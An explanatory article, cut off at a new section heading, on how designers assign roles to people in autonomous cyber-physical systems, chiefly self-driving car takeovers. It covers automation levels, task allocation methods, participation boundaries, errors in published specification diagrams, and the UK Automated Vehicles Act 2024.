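# Keeping people in the control loop of autonomous cyber-physical systems: assigning roles and setting the limits of participation

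## What it means to keep a person in the control loop

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include cars, drones, fly-by-wire aircraft, production lines and surgical robots. Seshia, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Design Automation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress that the machine's behaviour depends on the computing and the physics together, so engineers cannot get each part right on its own and then connect them. In automatic braking, for example, where the car stops depends on how long the computer takes to recognise an obstacle, the car's weight and the grip of its tyres.

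Many of these machines also depend on people. Seshia and colleagues list this among seven characteristics that make cyber-physical systems hard to design. Their examples include the partly automated car, whose controller must interact with a driver and pedestrians, and the surgical robot, which shares its task with a doctor or nurse. Engineers call such systems "human-in-the-loop".

In *Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gil, Albert and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for involving a person: the machine cannot do a task completely or correctly alone, or the person wants to do it. They did not expect full autonomy in the short or medium term. Driverless taxis have since begun operating on some city streets, but most cars with driving automation still rely on a driver.

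### The loop and its four stages

The control loop is a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing that the software repeats for as long as the machine runs. Each pass changes the physical situation that the next one starts from. On a motorway, for example, a car's cameras and radar detect the lane markings and measure the distance to the lorry ahead. The software compares that distance with the one it should keep and finds that the gap is closing. The response it computes is to brake gently and hold the lane. The brakes and steering carry this out, the car slows, and the sensors measure the new gap.

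Gil, Albert and colleagues point out in *Engineering Human-in-the-Loop Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that a person can join at any of the four stages. At the monitoring stage, the person helps to identify a situation. For example, a driver recognises that someone the sensors have registered only as a pedestrian is a police officer directing traffic. At the analysis stage, the person shares in the decision. The 2019 paper borrows an example from earlier research on vehicle automation, in which a cyclist has fallen at speed and become a fast-moving object that software would struggle to classify but a human would understand at a glance. At the planning stage, the person helps to choose the next actions, such as leaving at the coming exit to avoid a closed lane. At the execution stage, the person directs the action or carries it out, which in a car usually means taking the wheel.

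These contributions require very different things of the person. Someone in any seat can answer a question about a blocked lane by looking once and pressing a button, but steering requires a licensed driver in the driver's seat who knows what the surrounding traffic is doing. A designer therefore has to specify whether the person's role in each task is to supply information, to decide, or to control and execute.

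Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* that as machines take over perception and decisions, people move away from low-level control and towards analysing, reasoning and planning jointly with the machines. They argue that this collaboration requires each partner to have a model of the other's state, abilities and intentions.

### In, on and out of the loop

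A person is in the loop when the system needs that person's input to complete a task. A person is on the loop when the system can complete the task alone while the person watches and may step in. A person out of the loop has no part in the task while it runs.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, which Gil and colleagues reproduce. These levels help to define exactly when a human is in, on or out of the loop. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, so the human is in the loop. At level 6 the computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it, so the human is on the loop. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and reports afterwards, so the human is out of the loop for that job.

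If the person does not respond, a level 5 system does not act, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead. Waiting for approval is harmless when a computer is about to delete some files, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while it waits. Anyone who puts a driver in the loop must therefore also decide what the car does if the driver does not respond.

Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for a person who is supposed to be supervising but has lost track of what is going on. A driver looking at a phone while the car steers may be out of the loop in this sense, even though the system's design puts them on the loop. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from the gap between a person's assigned role and their actual awareness.

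### The levels of driving automation

Road vehicles have their own scale, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes as J3016. The current revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is dated 20 September 2026 and introduces new short descriptions of the six levels, with a warning that these are not the formal definitions. The level names in the table come from the 2021 edition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a counterpart, ISO 22736, whose revision began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

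| Level | Name (2021) | What the feature does | What the person does (2026 descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained steering or speed control | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Supports steering or speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supports steering and speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
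| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under defined conditions | Need not drive to mitigate risk |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives in all conditions in which humans can | Need not drive |

A level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, so the same car can operate at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 2 an hour later. The levels also describe the person's intended role, regardless of what the person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A designer can therefore use the scale to determine what a feature requires of the person, but not whether the person will do it.

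Engineers call the "defined conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the developer designed the feature. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. The guide treats a stated level and domain as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

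The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the person's job more than any other. At Level 2, the driver is a supervisor who must watch the road all the time while the car steers and brakes. The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that the whole safety case for such features depends on the supervisor's ability to intervene effectively. He adds in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between supervised and driverless features, and that the resulting confusion leads drivers to underestimate the need for constant attention.

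At Level 3, the supervising driver becomes a fallback-ready user, who does not have to watch the road but must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to both requests to intervene and obvious vehicle failures. *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), from the European project FAME, reproduces this 2021 definition. "DDT" stands for the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. Level 3 features are designed on the assumption that such a user is available, unlike features at Levels 4 and 5.

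A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when continuing the trip is impossible or unwise. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), the term covers both where the car stops and how it behaves there. A Level 4 or Level 5 system has to reach that state without the user's help, whereas a Level 3 system relies on the user first. SAE International's 2021 edition illustrates a sequence in which the user fails to respond to a request to take over and the car uses a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane. A lane of a busy motorway is a poor place to stop, which is one reason it matters so much that the user responds to the request.

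### A car approaching a city

A self-driving car is travelling along a motorway towards a city. Its operational design domain includes the motorway but not the city streets, so a person must be driving by the time the car leaves the motorway. Gil and colleagues use this example throughout their 2019 paper. The transfer of control from the machine to the person, called a takeover, is one of the seven driving tasks they analyse.

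Before the driver takes over, the car must check whether a person with the right abilities is available and whether the situation allows the transfer. If the driver's seat is empty, for instance, the takeover cannot go ahead. If both checks pass, the car notifies the driver, the driver confirms, and the car transfers control and then displays the new driving mode. If a check fails or the driver does not respond as expected, the car needs a fallback plan that leaves it in a safe state.

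In one example of a limit, from Gil and colleagues, the task fails if the driver hasn't completed it within ten seconds of the notification. A car at 120 kilometres per hour covers about 333 metres in that time. Over that distance, a driver who was reading email has to look up, work out where the car is and what the traffic around it is doing, and take hold of the wheel.

Gil and colleagues place their car at "L3" but require its driver to stay attentive at all times, which describes Level 2 in SAE's scheme. Yet their account of the takeover allows for a driver who is texting or talking, which fits Level 3 much better. The distinction affects the design because a supervising driver should already know what the traffic is doing, while a fallback-ready user may have to work that out from scratch.

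They apply the same label to two fatal crashes, describing both a Tesla that hit a truck in 2016 and an Uber vehicle that struck a pedestrian in 2018 as driving in "L3 AutoPilot mode". The Tesla had a Level 2 feature, and the Uber was a prototype with a test driver on board to watch the road. In their reading of the investigations, which does not depend on the label, both cars had technical faults that included integrating the human badly into the driving.

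### Three problems and three principles

Gil and colleagues identify three problems in cases like these. One is the "hand-off" problem, in which the car can no longer drive itself and the driver must regain control in a short time, whatever they are doing. The approach to the city is a mild version because a map shows the boundary well in advance, whereas a sensor failure comes without that notice.

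Poor feedback is another problem. If a car slows without explanation, the driver may misread the reason, lose trust in the system and be poorly prepared to override it. Damm and colleagues note that pilots' mistaken beliefs about an autopilot's state have led to multiple crashes.

Automation can also increase a driver's mental workload, because the driver has to monitor the automation as well as the road, and each additional support system adds its own signals. Too little work is a hazard too, and Gil and colleagues (2020) cite a long line of research on avoiding both overload and underload.

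Three design principles answer these problems. Gil and colleagues arrange them as a pyramid.

The person should complement the machine's functions so that together they accomplish everything the system is for. This requires a controlled way to pass the task back and forth. The person must be able to take control, and the car must be able to detect what the person is doing.

The middle layer is understandability, where the framework separates information that follows an action (feedback) from information that precedes one (feedforward). A display confirming manual mode is feedback, and a notice that the motorway section ends in two kilometres is feedforward.

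Managing attention comes at the top. The car has to attract enough of the driver's attention for the task without disturbing them needlessly, so it should give a discreet prompt to a driver who is already watching the road and a conspicuous alarm to one who is distracted.

Gil and colleagues report no experiment that compares the layers, so their ranking rests on argument. They put attention at the top partly because they associate it with a good user experience, but their own evidence suggests that attention matters more than that. They write that most reports on the 2016 and 2018 crashes agree that the drivers were not attentive, and they use all three principles to analyze the hand-off problem. The pyramid is probably best taken as an order in which to do the design work, and it would mislead a designer who used it to decide what to sacrifice.

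The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial process control and aircraft, describes a difficulty that underlies all three problems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with the rare, hard cases. Automation also removes the routine work that kept the operator in practice, so skills fade. In addition, people are poor at watching a process for long periods when almost nothing happens. Better automation makes the problem worse, because the rarer the interventions become, the less prepared the operator is for each one. For example, a driver who takes the wheel only when the software reaches its limits drives little, and a disproportionate share of that driving is difficult.

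### From describing roles to designing them

The research behind Gil and colleagues' framework began by classifying what people do in these systems. In 2013, Sirajum Munir and colleagues set out a taxonomy of human-in-the-loop applications. They identified a central challenge in building models of human behaviour into the formal methods of feedback control. Control engineers normally work with components whose response they can write as an equation. They can predict a motor's speed from its voltage, for example, but they have no equally reliable equation for how a driver responds to a chime.

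In a 2015 survey, David Nunes and colleagues built on that taxonomy by adding a classification of the roles people play. Gil and colleagues repeat the survey's complaint that most systems still treat the human as "an external and unpredictable element in the control loop", even when the person is essential to the work.

Other researchers had addressed parts of the design problem. Javier Cámara and colleagues extended Rainbow, a framework for software that adapts itself while running, to assess when to involve a person, but only to carry out changes. Lorrie Cranor offered a way to find likely human failures before anyone builds a system, but only for computer security. Gil and colleagues concluded from their review that designers still lacked an engineering method for specifying a person's participation. Their 2019 paper provides a set of concepts, a notation and an execution model, which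 they tried out on a prototype car. Their 2020 paper covers an earlier stage of development, in which designers state how much attention each task demands, choose the signals accordingly and simulate the result with quick prototypes before building the system.

Damm and colleagues have since widened the scope to operating rooms, crisis management and communication between cockpit and control tower. Their architecture includes each partner's beliefs about the surroundings and its confidence in them, because a person and a machine can interpret the same scene differently.

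## Dividing the work between person and machine

A designer has to decide what the person and the machine will each do before the two can compare their readings of a scene. The first step is to list the tasks that need a person and give that person a role in each. Gil and colleagues give two reasons for involving a person, the machine's limits and the person's wishes, and a designer can use them to test each task. Keeping the lane on a clear motorway does not need a person, but driving through a city does if the software cannot handle city streets. A driver may also want to take the wheel on a mountain road that the software could manage.

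Choosing the role is harder, and researchers have proposed several methods for it since the 1950s.

### Comparing abilities

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, compared what people and machines do well, as groundwork for a national air traffic control system. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) presents the comparison as a table. Machines are faster and stronger, repeat actions consistently, handle many channels of information at once and reproduce stored data exactly. People tire and attend mostly to one channel, but they remember principles and strategies, reason from particular cases to general ones and cope better with variation. The resulting method, nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at", is to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator.

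Gil and colleagues reproduce a version for road vehicles. The machine's strengths include constant vigilance, quick reactions to known situations, sensing in poor visibility and control at the limits of the tyres' grip. The person is better at resolving ambiguous or novel situations, reading the intentions of other road users and making ethical decisions. Their strengths partly overlap.

The list gives a designer a sensible first draft within an hour, but it goes out of date. In 2014 Cummings called a traffic officer's gestures extremely difficult for a driverless car to follow. Several cities in the US and China now have fully driverless passenger services, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee also heard of hesitant vehicles, unexpected manoeuvres and disjointed interactions with emergency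 services. Unusual situations therefore remain a weakness, though a smaller one. A designer who divides work by ability has to repeat the comparison when the software changes.

Cummings refines the comparison by adding uncertainty. She starts from Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skill, on rules and on knowledge, and adds expertise as a fourth kind. Holding a lane is a skill, a practised response to a visible error. Giving way at a junction means recognising which rule applies. Finding a way past a crash that blocks the road takes knowledge of how traffic works, and expertise comes from having handled many such problems under different conditions. Skills are the easiest to automate and expertise the hardest, but automating any of the four also requires reliable sensors and little uncertainty. Under her scheme, the assignment of a task therefore depends on the conditions.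 Lane keeping suits the machine on a dry motorway, but much less in a snowstorm that hides the markings.

### Setting the machine's authority

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how much the machine may do without asking, which a comparison of abilities does not settle. The table applies the levels to the decision of whether the car should leave the motorway early to avoid a closed road.

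| Level | Division of authority | The early exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job, then turns it over to the computer to implement | The driver plans the detour and the car follows it |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The car lists the possible routes |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option | The car lists the routes and recommends one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not do | The car picks a route and the driver may ignore it |
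| 5 | The computer acts if the human approves | The car takes the exit if the driver presses "yes" |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the human stops it | The car announces the exit and takes it unless the driver cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts and always reports | The car takes the exit, then shows the new route |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports if asked | The new route appears only if the driver opens the map |
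| 9 | The computer acts and decides what to report | The software judges whether the detour is worth mentioning |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act and whether to report | The car may reroute without telling anyone |

Published versions of the scale differ in ways that affect a design. At level 6, the human has plenty of time to stop the action in Gil and colleagues' version, but only a restricted time to veto it in Cummings's table. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car that announces its exit two kilometres ahead gives the driver a minute to object, while one that announces it 200 metres ahead gives six seconds. A specification should therefore state how long the human has to object, as well as the level.

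A single level also does not show where the person takes part. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. When an officer is directing traffic at a junction, for example, the driver might tell the car what the signal means, and the car might then choose its path and drive on. In this design, analysis has a low level of automation, and decision and action have high ones. A single level could not distinguish it from the design for the approach to the city, where the car detects the end of the motorway and picks the moment for the transfer, and the person drives.

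It is much less certain that such scales predict how well people will perform. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with his suggestion that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they welcome models that also include teamwork and trust. Cummings defends the levels on narrower grounds, arguing that they were never intended as rigid design criteria but give engineers a language for discussing competing designs. That seems the right use for them. A level can specify who has authority over the early exit, but the designer still has to test whether drivers notice the announcement.

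### Giving the person a job

Gil and colleagues use three roles, each defined by the person's job rather than the degree of automation. In a monitoring task, the person acts as a sensor, supplying information the machine cannot easily measure or correcting a reading that looks wrong. In a decision-making task, the person chooses among options the system has prepared or decides independently. In a control and execution task, the person leads the task and carries it out, alone or with the system's help.

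In the narrow sense used here, a passenger who tells the car that the road ahead is flooded is monitoring. A supervising driver at Level 2 has a much larger job, which includes watching the road, deciding whether to step in, and steering if necessary. A designer who classified that whole job as monitoring would specify only the watching.

Roles of this kind also apply in factories. *Symbiotic Integration of Human Activities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Fantini, Leitao and colleagues, sets out what a machine operator and a production manager need in four phases: detecting a problem, deciding on a response, carrying it out and reporting it. When a tool breaks, the operator notices, decides what to do and replaces the tool, but may need the manager's authorisation to rework a damaged part. None of Gil and colleagues' roles covers reporting, yet often only a person can do it. For example, only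 the driver can explain why they grabbed the wheel, although the car can log when it happened.

### Seven driving tasks

Gil and colleagues select seven tasks for their self-driving car. Two are driving modes and five are transfers of control.

| Task | Control passes | Started by | Urgent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Supervised autonomous driving | No transfer | – | – | The car keeps its lane and distance while the driver watches |
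| T2 Supervised manual driving | No transfer | – | – | The person drives while the car checks the person's state |
| T3 Handover | Person to car | Person | No | The driver orders the car to take over the driving |
| T4 Driver reassuming control | Car to person | Person | Not specified | The driver turns the wheel on seeing a danger |
| T5 Emergency handover | Person to car | Car | Yes | The driver has fallen asleep |
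| T6 Takeover | Car to person | Car | No | The car is approaching a city |
| T7 Emergency takeover | Car to person | Car | Yes | A sensor fails |

They separate T6 from T7 because urgency changes the design of the transfer. At the edge of a city, the car can wait for the driver to put away a laptop, but after a sensor failure it has to bring itself into a safe situation while it transfers control. In T7, the person may also have to solve a hard problem with bad information. Before Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice caused its air-data sensors to give the pilots false readings, and according to Cummings, the pilots lacked the knowledge and expertise to cope.

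A designer can use direction, initiator and urgency as a checklist. Two directions, two possible initiators and two degrees of urgency make eight kinds of transfer, but the framework has five. T4 combines two kinds, since it covers both a driver who turns the wheel to avoid a danger and one who simply feels like driving. The car can ask the second driver to confirm, but asking the first could use up the time needed to swerve. The framework also lacks a non-urgent transfer that the car proposes, such as an offer to drive as it joins the motorway, and an urgent one that the person requests, perhaps because of sudden dizziness. Some cars may not need all eight, but a designer should leave one out only by deliberate choice.

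### What a division of tasks leaves out

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject allocating tasks by relative ability. Such methods are based on the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the rest of the work. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

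None of the seven driving tasks exists in an ordinary car. When software takes over the steering, the driver has a new job: watching the software. Cummings reports that focused attention is very difficult to sustain for more than 20 to 30 minutes. At 120 kilometres per hour, a supervising driver reaches that point after 40 to 60 kilometres.

Even a clear advantage for the machine can create work elsewhere. Fitts's list counts consistency simply as a strength, but Cummings describes self-driving mining trucks that steer so consistently that they would wear ruts in the road and hinder trucks with human drivers. To prevent this, programmers have to add some variation to the self-driving trucks' paths.

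*The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the problem to the origins of the discipline. Fitts mainly proposed to address the human factor through training, design and automation, partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were compared with. However, the 1951 report already raised some of the difficulties that Bainbridge later called ironies.

Another objection is that a task list with one name beside each entry implies that the person and the machine can each work alone, when many tasks succeed only because both contribute. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing its engines. The captain decided to ditch, while the flight-control system trimmed the aircraft, calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the pitch, so the landing depended on both.

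### An interdependence table for entering the city

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) develops this second objection into a design procedure. The designer breaks an activity into steps and rates each party on each step, first as a performer and then as a supporter of the other party. A performer can do the whole step, can do it but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. A supporter can make the other's work more efficient, can make it more reliable, is indispensable, or cannot help. The designer uses these ratings to work out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do.

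The table below applies a shortened form to T6, with one performer for each step. The ratings are plausible judgements for a car like the one Gil and colleagues describe, and a development team would replace them with test results.

| Step | Performer | Support from the other party | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the motorway is ending | Car: can do it, from its map | Driver: adds reliability, for example by spotting a diversion sign | A display of where the car expects to stop driving |
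| Judge whether the driver is ready | Car: needs help, because sensors show posture and gaze but not understanding | Driver: indispensable, by confirming | A request that names whatever is still missing |
| Understand the surrounding traffic | Driver: can do it, but not reliably just after looking up | Car: adds reliability, because it has tracked nearby vehicles throughout | A simple picture of those vehicles, including any behind |
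| Hold lane and speed until the transfer | Car: can do it | Driver: adds reliability, by braking for a missed hazard | An override that works at any moment |
| Drive into the city | Driver: can do it | Car: adds reliability, through emergency braking | A clear notice that control has passed and which aids remain on |
| Stop safely if the driver does not respond | Car: can do it, less reliably in dense traffic | Driver: cannot help | A manoeuvre that needs nothing from the driver |

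In five of the six steps, the other party has something to add. In the traffic step, the person has just looked up from a screen, while the car has been tracking the lorry in the next lane for several minutes. So although a list of abilities would assign interpreting traffic to the person, the design should have the car pass on what it has tracked. In Gil and colleagues' breakdown of T6, the car requests attention, asks the person to move to the driver's seat and take the wheel, turns down the radio, notifies the driver, transfers control and reports the new driving mode. None of these actions describes the surrounding traffic, so the table adds a requirement that their list lacks.

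The method answers the dependence objection better than it answers Dekker and Woods's. It still begins with ratings of ability, and a team can rate only the steps it has thought of, so filling in a table would not have revealed the ruts in the mine road. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their approach with the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster response contest in which a team's result reflects all of its engineering, not only this method. The main reason to use interdependence tables is therefore that they reveal requirements. For a transfer as short as T6, a table takes an afternoon to complete, which is worthwhile if it reveals even one missing signal.

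### What a wrong label does to the design

Every task in Gil and colleagues' framework has an autonomy level, which affects the role the person can play, so an error in the level can affect the whole design. The car they describe is labeled Level 3 but needs a supervising driver, as at Level 2. An engineer relying on that label could reasonably leave out continuous checks on the driver's attention, because a Level 3 fallback-ready user may look away. The driver would then be told to watch the road without any continuous check that they were doing so.

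The correct label is Level 2, because the paper describes the car's functions as lane keeping with adaptive cruise control. With that label, T1 becomes the most demanding task on the list, and the car has to check the driver's attention for as long as it steers. T6 becomes easier because one of its conditions, high attention, should already be met. A driver who fails that check has been neglecting T1 and should have received a warning earlier. In T7, the driver may have to steer immediately.

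A team could keep the Level 3 label instead and change the car. T1 would no longer be a collaborative task, because the person would not be supervising, and the machine would have to catch every hazard the supervisor was meant to catch. In T6, requests to look up and take the wheel would become a normal part of driving, so the designer would have to allow time for them. In T7, the car would need enough working sensors to keep driving while the person returned to the task. A team that chooses the label for marketing reasons may not realize that it has committed to building this much more expensive car.

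Asking a person to move into the driver's seat fits neither label, because it makes sense only if the car was driving with that seat empty. A supervising driver must already be in the seat, and in practice so must anyone who has to take the wheel within seconds. A car that allows an empty driver's seat should be able to come to a safe stop without help, as at Level 4.

Supervision is a reasonable role for people in some systems. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, drew on a survey of 113 practitioners who work with self-adaptive software and concluded that industry prefers people on the loop, because a person who takes part in every adaptation becomes a bottleneck. The supervisor of a web service can often check it from time to time and correct mistakes afterwards. A driver at Level 2 has to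 watch continuously and may have only a second or two to act, so the argument for people on the loop does not apply to the car.

### Roles in British law

Lawmakers have begun to define these roles too. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that depends on a supervising driver fails this test however well it steers, and the person in the seat is its driver. Gil and colleagues' car, whose driver is always attentive, would also fail.

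For a vehicle that passes, the government's authorisation must state whether each self-driving feature works with or without a "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in position to control it but is not controlling it while the feature is engaged. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that this person must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed and within the alcohol and drug limits, but need not watch the road. Watching a film on the car's built-in screen would be acceptable, because the screen switches off when the car signals that the person must take over. Using a mobile phone would remain illegal. The role closely resembles that of SAE's fallback-ready user.

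The same person can change legal role several times on one trip. Task T3 turns a driver into a user-in-charge, and task T6 turns that person back into a driver. While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally not liable for how the car drives. That protection ends when the time allowed for the takeover runs out, so the person can become legally responsible before taking physical control. The protection still applies if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response.

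When a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, whether or not anyone is on board. It is an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in position to control it unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The Act also makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test.

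One provision divides a single task between car and person. If a police officer directs a car with a user-in-charge to stop or turn, the car may respond by demanding a takeover at once and telling the person what the officer wants. The software then does not have to comply with the instruction itself, but it still has to recognise the instruction and pass it on in a form the person can understand.

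Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, so no one yet holds the role of user-in-charge. The rules on permits for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

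Rules on what sellers may call their cars will also take effect before the authorisation scheme. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons, marketing to British users may describe a vehicle as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" only if the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. A separate offence will cover other wording that is likely to mislead people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. Tesla has already renamed its "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" elsewhere in Europe. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links the change to the company's efforts to win EU and UK approval.

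## Setting the limits on when the machine may call on a person

A role such as driver or user-in-charge defines what the person is there to do. The car's software must also determine whether it may call on that person at a given moment, how long to wait for a response, and what to do if the attempt fails. The participation boundary is the set of conditions and limits that govern these decisions.

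### Six questions

Gil and colleagues work out the boundary for each task by asking why, where, who, when, what and how. The table gives the answers for T6, the takeover as the car approaches a city.

| Question | What the designer specifies | Answer for T6 |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the task need a person? | Triggering event | The car, driving itself, detects that it is about to leave its operational design domain |
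| Where does the person take part? | Collaborative task | Takeover |
| Who can do it? | Human profile | A driver, meaning someone with a driving licence |
| When is it feasible? | Precondition | The driver is in the driver's seat, attention is high, hands are on the wheel and the radio is not loud |
| What do the two parties do? | Actions | The car notifies, the driver confirms, the car transfers control and reports the new mode |
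| How must the task run? | Constraint | It takes less than ten seconds |

A seventh element is the fallback plan, which for T6 is to drive the car to a minimal risk condition.

### The takeover, step by step

When the event occurs, the car checks whether anyone fits the profile. If nobody does, it goes straight to the fallback plan. If a driver is present, it tests the four parts of the precondition, runs a preparatory action (such as asking the driver to take the wheel) for each part that fails, and tests again.

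Once all four parts hold, the car announces the takeover, and the driver confirms it by moving the steering wheel or pressing the brake. The car keeps testing the precondition throughout, so a driver who lets go of the wheel hears the request to take it again. If the ten-second limit expires during this process, the car cancels the task and carries out the fallback plan.

The car tries to repair a failed precondition but gives up at once if nobody fits the profile, so where a designer puts a condition determines what happens when it fails. A requirement that the driver be sober belongs in the profile, because a prompt cannot make a drunk driver sober in ten seconds.

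Gil and colleagues are ambiguous about when the ten seconds start. In one passage, they start the clock when the car notifies the driver, but in their execution model the limit also covers the time the car spends preparing the driver. Suppose a driver needs six seconds to put away a laptop, look up and grip the wheel. If the ten seconds include this preparation, four remain for the takeover, and a car at 120 kilometres per hour may travel 333 metres in total. If the clock starts only at the notification, the driver has ten seconds after preparing, and the car may travel 533 metres.

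The second reading also leaves a gap. A driver who ignores the request to look up never reaches the notification, so the time limit never starts running and the fallback plan is never triggered. Setting one limit for the preparation and another for the whole task would close the gap. However, a fixed limit may be the wrong kind. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, proposes a time budget equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

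The event also needs a specified distance from the end of the motorway, which the published diagram does not give. A car that continues at 120 kilometres per hour for the full ten-second wait and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 611 metres to stop, so the event has to occur at least that far before the motorway ends.

### Opportunity, willingness and capability

Gil and colleagues choose the human parts of a precondition using a model that Eskins and Sanders published in 2011 for analysing security problems whose outcome depends on people. The model sorts the relevant factors into three groups. Opportunity covers the prerequisites in the person's situation, such as being in the right place. Willingness is how inclined the person is to do the task now, which stress, workload or motivation can change. Capability, which Gil and colleagues call capacity, covers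 skills, training and physical or mental ability.

The groups differ in how much the car can do about them in the seconds before a takeover.

| Condition in T6 | Group | What the car can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the driver's seat | Opportunity | Ask the driver to move, which is slow and hardly safe at speed |
| Hands on the wheel | Opportunity | Ask the driver to take it |
| Radio not loud | Opportunity | Turn it down |
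| Attention high | Willingness | Alert the driver |
| Driving licence (from the profile) | Capability | Nothing |

The precondition does not test capability. The only check is the licence in the profile, which shows that someone could drive on the day of the test. A driver who has hardly steered for a year, or who is ill, would satisfy every condition in T6. Gil and colleagues list experience and training as variables that a designer could add, but their own conditions include no such variables, which shows how easily a team can omit them. They were probably left out because no sensor in the prototype measures skill, whereas a camera can detect where someone is looking.

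Treating attention as part of willingness is also awkward, because a driver may be watching the road but not want to take over, or be willing to help but asleep. T6 handles the first case through the confirmation, which a driver who does not want control can withhold. A task without a confirmation would need separate conditions for attention and consent.

### Checking the diagrams against each other

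Gil and colleagues specify each task in two diagrams. The task diagram contains the precondition, and the action diagram contains the preparatory actions and the condition that triggers each one. An action's trigger should be the negation of the part of the precondition that the action repairs. Their published diagrams for T6 and for T1, supervised autonomous driving, contain several errors when checked against this rule.

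| Task | Precondition | Trigger of the matching action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T6 | Attention is high | Attention is not high | Consistent |
| T6 | Hands are on the wheel | Hands are not on the wheel | Consistent |
| T6 | Radio volume is not high | Radio volume is not low | Conflict at medium volume |
| T1 | Hands are on the wheel | "Hands on wheel" is not false | Inverted |
| T1 and T6 | Location is "inDriverSeat" | Location is not "driverSeat" | Two names for one value |

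At medium volume, T6's precondition is met and the takeover can begin, but in the action diagram the car turns the radio down anyway. The only effect on the driver is quieter music.

The error in T1 matters more. "Not false" means true, so the request to take the wheel goes to a driver who is already holding it. A driver watching the road with both hands in their lap gets no request, so the precondition stays unmet. After five seconds, the limit for T1, the car carries out its fallback plan without having told the driver what was wrong. The two names for the driver's seat could cause a similar fault, because software that compared them literally would keep telling a driver already in the seat to move there.

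These errors did not spoil the prototype's reported behaviour. Its takeover code checks whether the radio is high, as the precondition requires, and in a test of T1 the car correctly asked a driver with free hands to take the wheel. But other teams would build from the diagrams. Gil and colleagues' 2020 paper gives low volume as the required value, which removes the radio conflict, but it introduces another error by coding the takeover notification in one place as a human-initiated action. In their method, such actions use input devices such as buttons and microphones, so a developer who followed that line would build a car that waits for the driver to announce the takeover.

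A person can miss such errors in a diagram, but a short program can find them by checking every combination of values. Seat, attention and hands have two values each, so T1 has only eight combinations, and the hands trigger is wrong in all of them.

### Choosing between asking and acting alone

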